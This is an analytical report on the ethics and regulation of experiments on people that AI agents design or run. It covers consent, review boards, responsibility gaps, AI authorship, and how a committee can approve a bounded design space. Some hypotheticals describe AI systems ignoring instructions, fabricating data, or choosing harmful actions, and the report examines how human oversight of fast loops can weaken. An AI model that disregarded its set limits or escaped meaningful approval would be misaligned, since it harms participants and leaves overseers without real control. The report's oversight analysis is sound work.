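They also found that if users differ enough from one another, an algorithm that always picks the option that looks best will learn almost as well as any other, and the harm to the minority nearly vanishes. Such an algorithm never gives anyone an apparently worse option for the sake of later users. Before allowing deliberate exploration on anything important, a reviewer could reasonably ask a company to show that it is necessary.

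Continuous testing is now an ordinary commercial service. JustAI's *Bandits at fleet scale* describes software that chooses which version of an email or notification to send to each audience and learns from the responses. The company reports running it across hundreds of campaigns for dozens of businesses at any time. The customer supplies the candidate messages and the goal, so people have at least written everything a recipient might see.

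### Are untested changes worse than experiments?

Many people outside research ethics find it strange that experiments should require review and consent. In *Experiments and Consent*, the blogger jefftk (2019) responded to an objection to Uber's testing of self-driving cars on public roads by pointing out that most fields do not require consent to experiments and that organisations experiment all the time.

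Meyer makes a stronger argument with the example of a chief executive who worries that employees are saving too little for retirement. The executive wonders whether a letter telling them what colleagues of the same age save would help. Sending the letter to everyone would raise no objections, but the executive wouldn't learn whether it worked. Sending it to a random half would answer the question, but people call this experimenting on employees. Meyer calls it the "A/B illusion" when people have more qualms about the test than about the untested change.

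*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants, covering nine areas from healthcare to autonomous vehicles. People often objected to a test comparing two policies even when they found neither objectionable. The studies show that this attitude is common, but they cannot show that it is mistaken. Some people may object to secrecy or to a company treating them as a source of data, and those complaints apply more to the test than to the policy.

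Still, Meyer is right about the retirement letter. The risk is low, the executive was going to send one letter or the other, and the employees benefit from the answer. In a 2015 post for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, Meyer limited the argument to low-risk studies of how a change affects the people subject to it, and excluded research on unrelated scientific questions.

Many company tests fall outside those limits. Meyer describes a casino executive who wanted to know whether gamblers would notice if slot machines kept 7% of their money instead of 5%. The casino installed both kinds. Gamblers used them equally and lost more on the 7% machines, so the company adopted 7% throughout its casinos and made more than $300 million from the change over a decade.

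AI-run testing also weakens the argument's assumption that, without the experiment, somebody would have imposed the new policy on everyone untested. When an agent invents 500 variants of a message and tries them all, no manager was about to impose any of them, and most would otherwise never have reached anyone. The defence is therefore much stronger for a system that chooses between two messages a company already wanted to send than for an agent that writes its own.

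At the other extreme, Linnet Taylor argues in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, that generative AI is an unregulated experiment on society. Taylor wants regulators to stop assuming that an experiment affects one visible group of people. This point applies well to a bandit algorithm, which affects everyone who uses the service. But if every product release counted as an experiment, committees would have to review products across most of the economy. It seems more practical to review only systems that deliberately vary what people receive to learn from their reactions, starting with those that can affect health, money or safety.

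Applying the Common Rule to companies could backfire. Meyer expects that firms would relabel their research as quality improvement and publish less of it. She prefers company review boards that include ethicists and lay people. Several firms have similar arrangements, though management almost always makes the final decision. Google has had an internal council that checks experimental designs since about 2007, and the genetic testing company 23andMe has sent most of its research to an outside committee since about 2009.

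Reviewing ordinary tests would take less work than it sounds. In a year, one full-time reviewer could spend about ten minutes on each of Google's 10,000 experiments. This calculation doesn't work for a system that changes its choices with every user, so a board would have to review the limits on those choices instead.

### Compliant, but not adequately protective

The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises the US health secretary, issued the main official statement on AI and the Common Rule in October 2022. The statement, *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research*, concluded that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of participants.

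SACHRP was mainly considering research that uses existing data. An exemption lets researchers reuse medical records or social media posts if the information is public or if they record it without identities. The government wrote this exemption before it was easy to identify people by combining datasets. Patients also cannot really refuse, because receiving care creates a record. SACHRP expected that even the few AI studies needing review would mostly count as minimal risk and qualify for a waiver of consent.

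The committee rejected two arguments that would have narrowed the rule further. One was that data are not "about" a person if the researcher isn't interested in that particular person, as when someone collects images of faces to train software. The other was that training or checking an algorithm is not research. SACHRP accepted this only for an algorithm that nobody will use beyond the original data. One meant for wider use should get the same oversight as a new diagnostic test.

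None of this deals with AI systems that run experiments, but the data exemption matters for them too. Explore Science's agents tested two additional hypotheses on answers that participants had already given. An agent with access to old, anonymous datasets could do this indefinitely, and most of its studies would never reach a committee. It might sometimes infer things that people had chosen not to disclose. SACHRP asked whether AI lets researchers create "virtual subjects" in this way and study them without following the rules.

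The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP) urged the health secretary to clarify what counts as public and to re-examine what "identifiable" means, which the Common Rule requires agencies to do regularly. It also wanted the government to consider harms to groups, which fit poorly into a system built around individuals. These recommendations are not binding, and in 2026 the Congressional Research Service still reported that the Common Rule does not cover research on non-identifiable private information.

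The 2024 workshop did not produce new requirements. Jenkins observed that many AI projects do not fit the definition of human subjects research and that many of the rest are exempt. Kevin McKee of Google DeepMind added that committees review surprisingly few of the AI projects that do involve participants. Other speakers wanted guidance on what to send to a committee, while one warned against giving overburdened committees more work. In August 2026, the OHRP entry in *Federal Guidance*, Harvard Catalyst's list for researchers, still appeared to be the 2022 SACHRP document.

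The ethics committee system may change. *Federal Public Policy Briefings*, from PRIM&R, a professional association for research oversight, advertised a session in September 2026 on proposals to reform it. Meanwhile, universities are writing their own rules. Marymount University's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* requires review of all AI research, whether or not it involves human subjects. That should cover every AI-run experiment at the university, but it will also send a committee many projects that could not hurt anyone.

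### The European Union and China

Unlike the Common Rule, which regulates research, the EU's AI Act regulates AI systems. Its Article 2 excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A purpose-built university system like AutoCog would probably fall outside the Act, although the commercial language models inside it would not. The Act leaves in place European countries' own laws on ethics review.

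The Act has strict rules for testing certain high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions, such as software for screening job applicants. Under Article 60, a company that wants to run such a test must submit a plan to a national authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company may generally go ahead, unless national law requires explicit approval. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once for up to six more. Article 61 requires informed consent, except in some law enforcement tests. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions about them.

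These protections apply when a company tests an AI system on people, not merely when an AI system tests something else on them, such as two versions of an advertisement. A bandit algorithm that picks reminder messages would therefore usually fall outside Article 60, as it falls outside the Common Rule.

The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and scheduled Articles 60 and 61 to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties on high-risk systems, but not the consent rules for testing. Separate, non-binding European guidelines on using generative AI in research reached a third version in May 2026, according to the newsletter *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* (2026).

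China's rules come closer to covering AI-run experiments as such. The Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, which ten government bodies issued on a trial basis, took effect on December 1, 2023. They apply to research on people, including surveys and observation, to research on laboratory animals, and to other work that may create ethical risks to health, the environment or public order. Companies must arrange review just as universities and hospitals do, even for privately funded research.

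Activities that need a second review by outside experts include developing highly autonomous systems that make decisions in situations with safety or health risks, and algorithms that can mobilise public opinion. An AI system that chose treatments for patients without a doctor's approval could well qualify. It is less clear whether an online shop's everyday testing counts as a scientific or technological activity. In August 2025, China's industry ministry published draft ethics rules specifically for AI.

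When an AI-run study spans several countries, its operator may have some choice about which rules apply. *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology* (Mollen, 2024) lists this problem, known as regulatory arbitrage, among its subjects. Regulatory arbitrage is easier with an online experiment than with a hospital trial, because the operator can move the experiment to another country without moving the participants.

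## Who is responsible when an AI system designs the study?

Someone has to be responsible for what happens to the participants in an AI-run study. *The Nuremberg Code*, the list of ten standards from the postwar trials, assigns that responsibility to the people who run the experiment. Three of its clauses are hard to apply when software runs the experiment.

### What the Nuremberg Code asks of experimenters

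The first clause requires everyone who "initiates, directs or engages in the experiment" to check the quality of the participants' consent, a personal duty that "may not be delegated to another with impunity". Researchers can therefore hand the task over, but they remain responsible for how well it is done. A nurse who explains a study to a patient shares the duty, but if a chatbot explains it, only the people who started and directed the study have the duty. They could meet it by reading a sample of the chatbot's explanations and asking participants a few questions to check their understanding, which would be much stronger evidence of consent than a recorded click on a form.

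The Code also requires that participants know the hazards they can reasonably expect. If an agent changes the experiment halfway through, later participants may still be given a description of the earlier version.

Another clause allows only "scientifically qualified persons" to conduct an experiment, with the highest skill and care at every stage. Read literally, it would bar software from conducting anything. A more useful reading is that the people in charge must be able to judge both the science and the software's choices. A psychologist who cannot tell why the agent chose a question would not qualify alone, and neither would an engineer who knows no psychology, but the two together might. (British law goes further for animal research and licenses each person who carries out procedures.)

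Finally, the scientist in charge must be prepared to end the experiment at any stage if continuing is likely to injure, disable or kill a participant. That requires both information and a way to act on it. If a closed loop recruits people while the researcher sleeps, the researcher is prepared only if the software pauses itself at signs of trouble or wakes someone up. The A-Lab can send an alert to a graduate student and wait, because it works with powder and the delay harms no one.

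The American rules are less explicit than the Code. SACHRP's *Attachment C* notes that the HHS regulations do not directly address investigators' responsibilities, although the FDA's do.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

The Code assumes that there will always be a suitable person to hold responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with machines that learn, there may not be. Put together with a later argument about weapons, the reasoning goes like this:

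1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control, meaning that they could have chosen to act differently.
2. They must also have known the relevant facts.
3. A machine that learns as it operates can do things that its maker could not foresee and its operator could not control.
4. The machine cannot answer for its own actions.
5. So when such a machine does harm, it may be that nobody is fairly responsible.

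Matthias explains that the operating instructions for an ordinary product pass responsibility from the manufacturer to the user. Someone who burns down a house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Matthias then imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had adjusted its own settings since leaving the factory. Nor was it a defect, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. An AI system running a closed-loop experiment learns in much the same way, and its errors affect the participants.

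In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and argues that no one can fairly be blamed. The programmers could not control what the weapon later learned, much as parents are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer did not choose the target. The weapon itself cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong, because respect for the people they kill requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths. Research participants are owed at least as much respect as enemy soldiers, so if Sparrow's premises hold for AI-run experiments, the same conclusion should apply to them.

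*Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* (Hosseini, Murad and Resnik, 2026), an essay in the Hastings Center Report, applies the argument to laboratory research and focuses mainly on the human overseer. It argues that an overseer who lacked training, did not know the system's limitations or could not check its results would not be fully responsible for the system's errors. The system would not be responsible either, because it is not a moral agent.

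This version of the gap is largely avoidable. A researcher who agrees to supervise a system without understanding it has already done something wrong, and so has an institution that appoints an untrained supervisor. Some systems may be impossible for anyone to supervise properly, but the researcher can decline to use them on people.

The premise about foresight is also weaker for experiments than for elevators. AutoCog's researchers could not predict which question it would ask next, but they could describe every kind of question it was able to ask. The investigator in a drug trial cannot predict which patient will react badly, and is still responsible for running the trial. Matthias argues that statistical knowledge of this kind is not enough, because knowing that 97% of elevators perform close to their best does not rule out a particular error. This is a reasonable argument about blame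 for that error, but people who run experiments accept a range of possible harms in advance. They can be responsible for accepting that range without knowing which harm will occur.

### Who could fill the gap

The simplest answer is that whoever deploys the system accepts the risk. Sparrow agrees when a weapon is merely unpredictable, so an officer who orders long-range artillery fire is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks blaming the officer becomes unfair only when a machine chooses targets for reasons of its own. Auto-Psych, which picks questions with a formula, is much closer to artillery. The AI Village's agents, which chose their own topic, are a harder case, although people gave them the goal and could have switched them off.

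Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, answer the charge of unfairness by proposing that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever an autonomous machine does. Someone who volunteers for this can hardly complain later. Universities already do something similar on a smaller scale. According to the University of Oregon's *Investigator Responsibilities*, a principal investigator must sign each application for research on people and agree to a standard list of duties. But some people are in no position to refuse, such as a doctoral student who signs for a system that the department has bought. The condition about high standing therefore matters.

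Strict liability makes an institution pay for harm whether or not anyone was at fault. Matthias notes that society already spreads the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. If a university had to compensate everyone injured in its AI-run studies, it would have a good reason to supervise the agents closely, and participants would not need to work out which organisation had made the mistake. Someone would still have to investigate what happened. Legislation on AI liability is moving slowly. The European Union has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, according to AIhub, so people harmed there must rely on other laws.

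A third reply is that supervisors already answer for work they did not do. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for autonomous weapons. Science has chains of command too. When a student leads a study at the University of Oregon, the faculty adviser also takes on the principal investigator's duties. *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science* recommends that at least some authors make sure that questions about any part of a paper are resolved, including parts they did not work on. The comparison is imperfect because an AI system cannot share the blame as a student can, so the supervisor bears all of it.

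In practice, too many people may be responsible rather than too few. Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald (2026), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values*, imagine an AI system that studies how much weight a roof can support but fails to account for heavy snow. The roof collapses and kills 50 people. They would consider holding responsible the people who reviewed the system's work, its developers and the company that sold it. Each could blame the others, so the paper recommends defining everyone's role clearly.

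Much of the disagreement depends on which kind of child an AI system resembles. Sparrow compares programmers to the parents of grown-up children. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, give the example of a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the damage, but the parent is responsible for failing to supervise. This comparison better fits a system that works within limits people set and that people can stop. Sparrow also compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control and too young to blame. But most people blame the adults who send children to fight. Someone who gives an uncontrollable system access to research participants is likewise responsible for that decision, whatever the system does next.

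### Can an AI system be an author or an investigator?

Researchers have had a more practical version of this debate, about authorship. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, an AI conference accepted three of four papers by "Carl", an AI system from the company Autoscience Institute. Humans contributed to the papers to varying degrees, and the reviewers did not know that the author was software.

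In *Authorship responsibilities*, Resnik and colleagues argue that AI systems should not be authors because an author must be able to take moral responsibility for the work. To be morally responsible for something, one must have caused it, had a duty concerning it and be a moral agent. AI systems can cause things, but the paper argues that they do not understand moral duties as people do and have no inner motivation to follow them. Many journals also require authors to consent to publication, and only a moral agent can give valid consent. Resnik and colleagues object to calling AI systems "scientists" for similar reasons.

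They respond to several objections:

- If an AI system does nearly all the work, perhaps no human deserves to be an author. They reply that people should then contribute more, preferably from the start.
- AI systems may become moral agents one day. They reply that an eight-year-old will probably become an adult, but cannot vote yet.
- The law may come to treat AI systems as persons, as it treats corporations. They reply that legal status does not settle the ethical question, and that corporations have had legal rights for over 130 years without being recognised as inventors.

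The weakest part of the argument is its account of moral agency. The paper concedes that some philosophers set a lower bar for moral agency and would say current systems have some of it. A more secure argument for the same conclusion is that even if a language model understood ethics perfectly, a university could not dismiss it, and a journal that barred it from publishing would not give anyone a reason to be more careful.

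Resnik and colleagues argue that scientists who use AI agents must oversee the agents carefully, disclose what the agents contributed, and remain accountable after publication by answering questions, sharing data and correcting mistakes. If an agent fabricates data, they would hold the human scientist morally responsible. They acknowledge that this may look harsh, since a principal investigator is not usually held fully responsible for a student's misconduct, but they think it would be indefensible to hold nobody responsible. American rules already allow a finding of research misconduct for recklessness, and Resnik and colleagues consider it reckless to use AI for research without reviewing the output. They also want clearer guidance on how to distinguish recklessness from negligence.

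Judged by tasks alone, the same reasoning might not prevent an AI system from being an investigator. OHRP interprets "investigator" as any individual involved in conducting research on people, and its examples include obtaining consent, interacting with subjects and communicating with the ethics committee. An AI agent could do all of these. But one investigator usually has overall responsibility for the study, and an agent cannot take that on, because a committee that suspended the study would need to deal with someone who could lose something by ignoring the decision.

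The case against an AI investigator is stronger than the case against an AI author. When too little human work has gone into a paper, Resnik and colleagues suggest that people could sometimes audit the data or repeat the experiment before publication. Neither check would protect participants, because the experiment has already been done to them. If nobody understands a proposed study well enough to be its investigator, the committee should refuse it until somebody does.

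Legal personhood for AI agents would not help either. Resnik and colleagues expect companies that sell or use AI agents to look for ways to avoid liability. If an agent were legally responsible for a study but owned nothing, these companies could avoid paying damages and an injured participant could be left without compensation.

Autoscience avoids the problem. Its co-founder Eliot Cowan told Undark that the standards built into Carl include not using human subjects.

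### A distressed participant

A hypothetical case shows how the duties might be divided. A psychologist gets approval for an online study of memory for photographs. An AI agent chooses the photographs from a library of 900 and may change its selection as results come in. After 40 participants, it finds that pictures of road accidents distinguish between two theories better than pictures of furniture, so it switches to the accident pictures, as its permissions allow. The next participant lost a brother in a crash a month earlier. He closes the study in distress and sends a message through the recruitment platform.

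Five parties were involved. The operator is the engineer who configured the agent and keeps it running, and the investigator is the psychologist.

| Party | Before the study | After the message |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Match the agent's permissions to the protocol and test what it tends to choose | Pause the agent and keep its records |
| Investigator | Look through the library, warn participants and arrange for someone to read messages | Contact the participant, offer help and report to the committee |
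| Institution | Appoint someone with the training and time to supervise | Pay for any help needed, without asking the participant to prove fault |
| Model developer | Tell customers about known faults and about changes to the model | Help to explain the model's choices and fix any fault |
| Recruitment platform | Describe the study accurately and give participants an easy way to leave | Pass the message on quickly |

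An ethics committee can usually oversee only the first three parties. The Common Rule gives no particular duties to companies that supply a model or recruit participants, so their duties here are moral unless a contract or another law imposes them. An institution would be wise to write those duties into the contract.

Who is to blame depends on facts an investigation could establish. If the psychologist never looked at the library, the fault is mainly the psychologist's, because the switch was foreseeable when the agent chose pictures only for how well they separated the theories. If the committee approved only neutral pictures and the engineer loaded the wrong library, the engineer is at fault. If the agent ignored instructions to avoid injuries, the developer may share the blame, especially if it knew the model did this and told no one. If the message went unread for two days while the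 agent showed pictures of accidents to 200 more people, whoever was supposed to read it bears much of the blame.

Everyone may also have behaved well. The psychologist might have checked the library and warned participants about accident scenes, and the man might have agreed anyway. Then nobody deserves blame, but the man should still get help. The same thing could have happened if a human had chosen the picture, so it would be odd to call this a responsibility gap.

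### Does science need autonomous tools?

All this work would be unnecessary if researchers did without autonomous agents, and Hosseini thinks they should. In an opinion piece for Newsday, Hosseini considers the claims that autonomous AI will improve health, cut costs and speed up work on problems such as climate change. The savings often leave out the cost of the people who check the results and redo the work after errors. On climate change, Hosseini argues that we already have the data and the plans, and need policies and conservation more. Instead of humans in the loop, Hosseini wants "AI in the loop", meaning tools that check and strengthen research that people design. (Hosseini and Resnik are also co-authors of all three 2026 papers discussed above, so the agreement among those papers is not independent support.)

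Scientists who use agents see more benefit in them. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, the computational biologist Natasha Latysheva predicts that researchers will start the day by reviewing what their agents did overnight and adjusting their direction. This is attractive for data analysis but less so for experiments on people, who will already have taken part before a researcher reviews the work.

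Necessity has long been an ethical requirement for research on people. Under the Nuremberg Code, an experiment must yield results that no other method could obtain. The Code applies this test to the experiment, not to its tools, but extending the test to autonomous tools seems reasonable where they add risk. An investigator could be asked what the agent achieves that a person choosing the next step would not. Convenience is a good enough answer for AutoCog's questions about imaginary products, but not for a study involving pain. A strong answer would be that the agent reaches a reliable result with fewer participants, although simulations so far conflict on whether AI-designed experiments do this.

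### Will human approval become a formality?

Requiring a person to approve each step may not protect participants much if that person stops paying attention. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) traces this worry to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article on the "ironies of automation". Automating a task leaves people to watch for rare, serious failures, but they lose the practice that would help them handle one. The people who approved the A-Lab's disputed 2023 paper missed such a failure. The paper reported 41 new compounds, but outside chemists concluded after publication that none was new.

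Human oversight of AI may weaken as experienced researchers retire. *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research* suggests that we may now be at "peak oversight", because today's clinicians trained before AI was widespread and their successors may have to supervise work they never learned to do.

Sparrow expected armies to drop human approval because a weapon that waits for permission will lose to one that does not. Laboratories are under less pressure to drop it, since waiting for approval may lose them a race to publish but does not expose them to attack. There is also some evidence that researchers are becoming more wary as they use AI more. In surveys by the publisher Wiley that da Silva and colleagues cite, the share of researchers using AI rose from 45% in 2024 to 62% in 2025, while the share worried about AI making things up rose from 51% to 64%. But researchers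 who report being worried may still find it hard to stay alert through hundreds of approvals.

Staying alert is difficult when harmful changes are rare. Suppose an agent proposes 20 changes a day and one in 1,000 would harm someone. The person approving them will see a harmful one about every 50 working days, with around 1,000 harmless ones in between. If the agent proposes 600 changes a day and each takes two minutes to check, checking them all would take 20 hours a day, so the person must skim or give up.

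The critics are probably right that approving every step of a fast experiment means little. Approval is more meaningful when a person sets the limits carefully and then reviews only the few proposals that come close to them. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI* demands that people be in charge, not merely in the loop, so that they can be held accountable. The paper is about using AI to prepare and review applications to oversight committees, but its demand also suits AI-run experiments. A committee could ask how many proposals the responsible person has rejected and how long each decision took. If that person has rejected none and spent four seconds on each, the institution has found someone to blame without giving them any real control.

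## How can a committee approve experiments that have not been designed yet?

If people set limits in advance and review only the proposals that come close to them, most experiments will run without anyone reviewing them first. An ethics committee that agrees to this is approving experiments that have not been designed yet, which the rule on amendments seems at first to forbid.

### The amendment rule

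Under the Common Rule, in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, researchers must get approval before amending an experiment, unless the amendment removes an immediate hazard to a subject. The FDA's rule, in eCFR's *IRB functions and operations*, is much the same.

Institutions apply the rule strictly. Michigan State University requires prior approval for every change to non-exempt research, "no matter how minor". According to SACHRP, the FDA and OHRP both regard an intentional departure from the protocol as a change that needs prior approval, so investigators cannot avoid the requirement by calling a change a one-off.

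In a closed loop, this would mean a wait before almost every cycle. If a committee had taken two weeks to approve each new pair of experiments after AutoCog's first, the reviews would have added eight weeks to a five-cycle run and almost two years to a 50-cycle run.

The rule has two shortcuts, but neither helps much. One is an exception for changes that eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to subjects, so software could not use it to try something new. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Changes to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to subjects* says such changes are expected to be rare, and gives investigators 5 business days to report them in studies of experimental devices and 14 in other studies. A fast loop of online experiments could go through many cycles in 14 business days.

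The other shortcut is for minor changes, which one experienced committee member can approve. It isn't obvious what counts as minor, and SACHRP (2011) made a separate recommendation on how to define it. Advarra, a company that runs ethics committees, gives spelling corrections, new study sites and new materials for participants as possible examples in *IRB Review of Changes to Previously Approved Research*. Adding a group of participants who get a new drug is generally more than minor, and so is removing safety monitoring. "New materials" is a risky category for AI-run experiments. In a drug trial, new materials might mean a leaflet, but in an online psychology study, the materials an agent writes are most of the experiment.

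### Approving a design space

A better solution is to write a protocol that describes a design space and the rule by which software will choose experiments from it. Running any experiment chosen this way then carries out the protocol and does not count as a change to it. The Common Rule can be read to allow this, because it defines approval as permission to conduct research "within the constraints set forth by the IRB" (eCFR), though it does not mention design spaces. Committees have already accepted a similar approach for Auto-Psych, which uses strict templates, and for AutoCog, which has a fixed range of designs.

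As a made-up example, suppose a university wants to know how background noise affects memory. Volunteers come to a laboratory and memorise words while noise plays. Software chooses the noise and the words for each round of volunteers. The protocol could divide the decisions like this:

| Feature | What the committee fixes | What the software may vary | What must go back to the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
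| Participants | Adults aged 18 to 65 with normal hearing | Nothing | Any new group, such as teenagers |
| Noise | 40 to 75 decibels, 30 minutes in total per person | Level and pattern | Anything louder or longer |
| Words | A library of 2,000 words that people have read | Choice and order | Words from outside the library |
| Consent text and payment | The full text, and $10 per person | Nothing | Any change |
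| Sample | At most 400 people | 20 to 40 people per round | A 401st person |
| Stopping | Pause if two people in a round leave because of discomfort | Nothing, except to stop sooner | Any looser rule |

The software is not allowed to influence payment, because a system optimizing for faster recruitment might find that higher pay attracts people who need the money and would otherwise refuse. The software may always stop sooner or turn the noise down. The protocol already permits these cautious steps, so nobody has to invoke the hazard exception to take them.

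People need to follow the last column too. Between their two human runs, Jagadish and colleagues widened AutoCog's design space so that the experts' ratings could be whole numbers on a scale instead of just 0 or 1. They did this to bring in a richer set of theories, and the change was harmless. Researchers will often have good scientific reasons to widen a space, but in a drug study, going from two doses to any dose up to a maximum would need a fresh review.

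Most experiments in a design space may sit at its edge, so reviewers should not judge the space by its middle. Prystawski and colleagues report that 453 of the 576 displays in Auto-Psych's coin-flip experiments used the longest sequences available. This is partly because there are far more possible long sequences than short ones, but it still put most participants at the edge of the space. A committee that allows sounds of up to 75 decibels for up to 30 minutes should lower those limits if it would be unhappy for most volunteers to reach them.

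### How the limits can fail

Some dangers come from combinations of an experiment's features. Suppose software controls ten features, each with five possible values. A committee can read all 50 values in an afternoon. At a minute each, it would need about 19 hours to review the 1,125 combinations of values from two different features, and 250 hours to review the combinations from three. There are almost 9.8 million possible complete experiments, so the committee can review only a tiny fraction of them.

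Parts of an experiment that are harmless alone can also be harmful together. A protocol might allow up to 200 milligrams of caffeine per session, about two cups of coffee, and up to four sessions a day. Both limits look reasonable, but together they allow 800 milligrams a day, about twice what health agencies usually consider safe for healthy adults. Or an agent might ask for a person's age in one questionnaire, their occupation in another and their village in a third. Together, the three answers may identify the person, even though no single answer does.

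The protocol can limit the total amount of caffeine as well as each single dose. It can also limit what the system learns about one person from its questions over the whole study. Neither limit helps with a combination that nobody has thought of. Having fewer adjustable features would help. With four features of five values each, there are only 150 pairs of values from different features, so a committee can check every pair.

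Another problem is drift, in which small permitted changes add up to a large one. If a protocol lets software change a setting by up to 10% per cycle, the setting can reach 2.6 times its original value after 10 cycles and 6.7 times after 20. The protocol therefore has to set a fixed maximum, even if it also limits the size of each step.

The software may also change if it learns from new data or if a supplier updates the model. The MRCT Center, a clinical research policy group in Boston, recommends in its *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) that committees ask whether the system is "locked" or keeps adapting, and what limits apply if it adapts. The framework also advises agreeing in advance on the risk levels that would trigger an amendment and a new review, or a return to an earlier version that performed acceptably. It is mainly for studies in which AI is the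 treatment or influences it, but the questions are just as useful when AI designs the study.

*Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes matching review to a project's stage of maturity, because committees struggle to keep up with iterative development. Eto was also on the task force behind the MRCT framework. Committees could review design spaces in stages too. The noise study might start with a maximum of 60 decibels and 50 volunteers, and the committee could consider 75 decibels after seeing the results. This would require one pause instead of dozens, and it would give people a chance to notice a bad combination while few volunteers have been exposed to it.

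### What adaptive clinical trials already do

Medical researchers have dealt with a version of this problem for years. They can change an adaptive trial in response to its results, but only in ways that the protocol set out before the trial began. They may stop it early, drop a dose, or enrol only the kind of patient who seems to benefit.

In June 2025, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and industry agree on common guidelines, endorsed a draft guideline on adaptive clinical trials. The FDA published the American edition as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). Under the draft, investigators should specify the number and timing of the interim analyses, the kind of change each could lead to, and the rule for deciding. If the number of participants can change, they must justify a minimum as well as a maximum. A trial that ends very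 early may show that a drug works before enough people have taken it to reveal its side effects.

When a change to the trial depends on results for each treatment group, the draft calls for an independent data monitoring committee. Its members have no other role in the trial and no conflict of interest, and at least one is a statistician with relevant experience. They see the results as they come in. The company and the investigators do not, partly because doctors who heard that a drug was doing badly so far might enrol fewer patients or different ones, and nobody could correct the results for that afterwards. The Common Rule is much less specific and requires adequate monitoring of the data for safety "when appropriate".

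The monitoring committee can overrule the plan. In an example from the draft, a trial compares two doses, and the plan is to keep the more effective one. The interim results show that the doses work about equally well, but the higher one has an unexpected safety problem. Because the planned rule covers only effectiveness, a closed loop that followed it exactly could choose the more dangerous dose over a trivial difference in effectiveness, so people need to be able to depart from the rule. Pink Sheet's *Adaptive Clinical Trials* reported that the FDA's final November 2019 guidance also allows this.

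The FDA draft favours automation in one case, when the odds of getting each treatment change during a trial. The company should not be involved in making that change, and software can make it without revealing which treatment is ahead.

Before an adaptive trial begins, statisticians often simulate it thousands of times under different assumptions and look at the extremes as well as the average, for example at how large the trial might get. A committee could ask for similar simulations of a design space. If the noise software runs through 10,000 simulated studies, reviewers can see how often it would choose 75 decibels and which combinations it chooses most often. The results are useful only to the extent that the simulated volunteers resemble real ones, and they will not reveal a harm that the simulation leaves out.

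But most adaptive trials change far less than a closed loop does. The draft advises companies to limit the number and complexity of adaptations in confirmatory trials, which test whether a treatment really works. One reason is that packing several trials into one leaves less opportunity to think about earlier results. Another is that the chance of a false positive can more than double if researchers change a trial's size based on the effect so far and then analyse the results with ordinary methods. A false positive is also an ethical problem, because participants will have taken risks for a wrong answer and patients may later take a drug that does nothing.

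One sensible approach is to let the loop explore, then test its conclusion in a separate experiment with a fixed plan. Auto-Psych and AutoCog both did this with preregistered follow-ups.

Drug companies generally praised the draft ICH E20 guideline but objected that justifying an adaptive design seems to take more effort than justifying a fixed one, according to *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026). They have a point when adapting spares patients from a worse treatment, because then it is the fixed design that needs defending. For AI-run experiments, the extra effort seems fair, because a protocol that permits 9.8 million experiments can go wrong in more ways than one that permits a single experiment.

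The draft is not yet in effect. The FDA marked it "Not for implementation" when it issued it in September 2025, and existing regional guidance stays valid until ICH agrees on a final version. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* reports that ICH adopted the final version of a different guideline at its June 2026 meeting. ICH scheduled its next meeting for November 17 and 18.

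### Giving fewer people the worse treatment

Some adaptive trials use response-adaptive randomization, which changes the odds of getting each treatment as results come in. This method resembles the bandit algorithms that choose which messages an app sends.

Suppose treatment A succeeds in 50% of patients and treatment B in 30%, and 1,000 people take part in a trial. If everyone got A, treatment would fail for 500 people. With an equal split, it would fail for 250 people on A and 350 on B. That is 600 in all, or 100 more than if everyone got A. With 800 people on A and 200 on B, it would fail for 400 on A and 140 on B. That is 540 in all, or only 40 more than if everyone got A.

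These figures make the 80/20 split look better than it would be in practice, because nobody knows at the start which treatment is better. If the trial splits the first 200 people equally and then switches to 80/20, 260 people get B and there are 52 extra failures. The uneven split also measures the difference between the treatments less precisely, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, compared with 6 for an equal split.

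Early stopping may do just as well. After 400 people in an equal split, a difference of 20 percentage points would usually be clear enough to end the trial. If the other 600 people then got A, there would again be 40 extra failures. So a committee should not assume that software that keeps adjusting the odds of assignment is better for participants than a simple trial with a good stopping rule.

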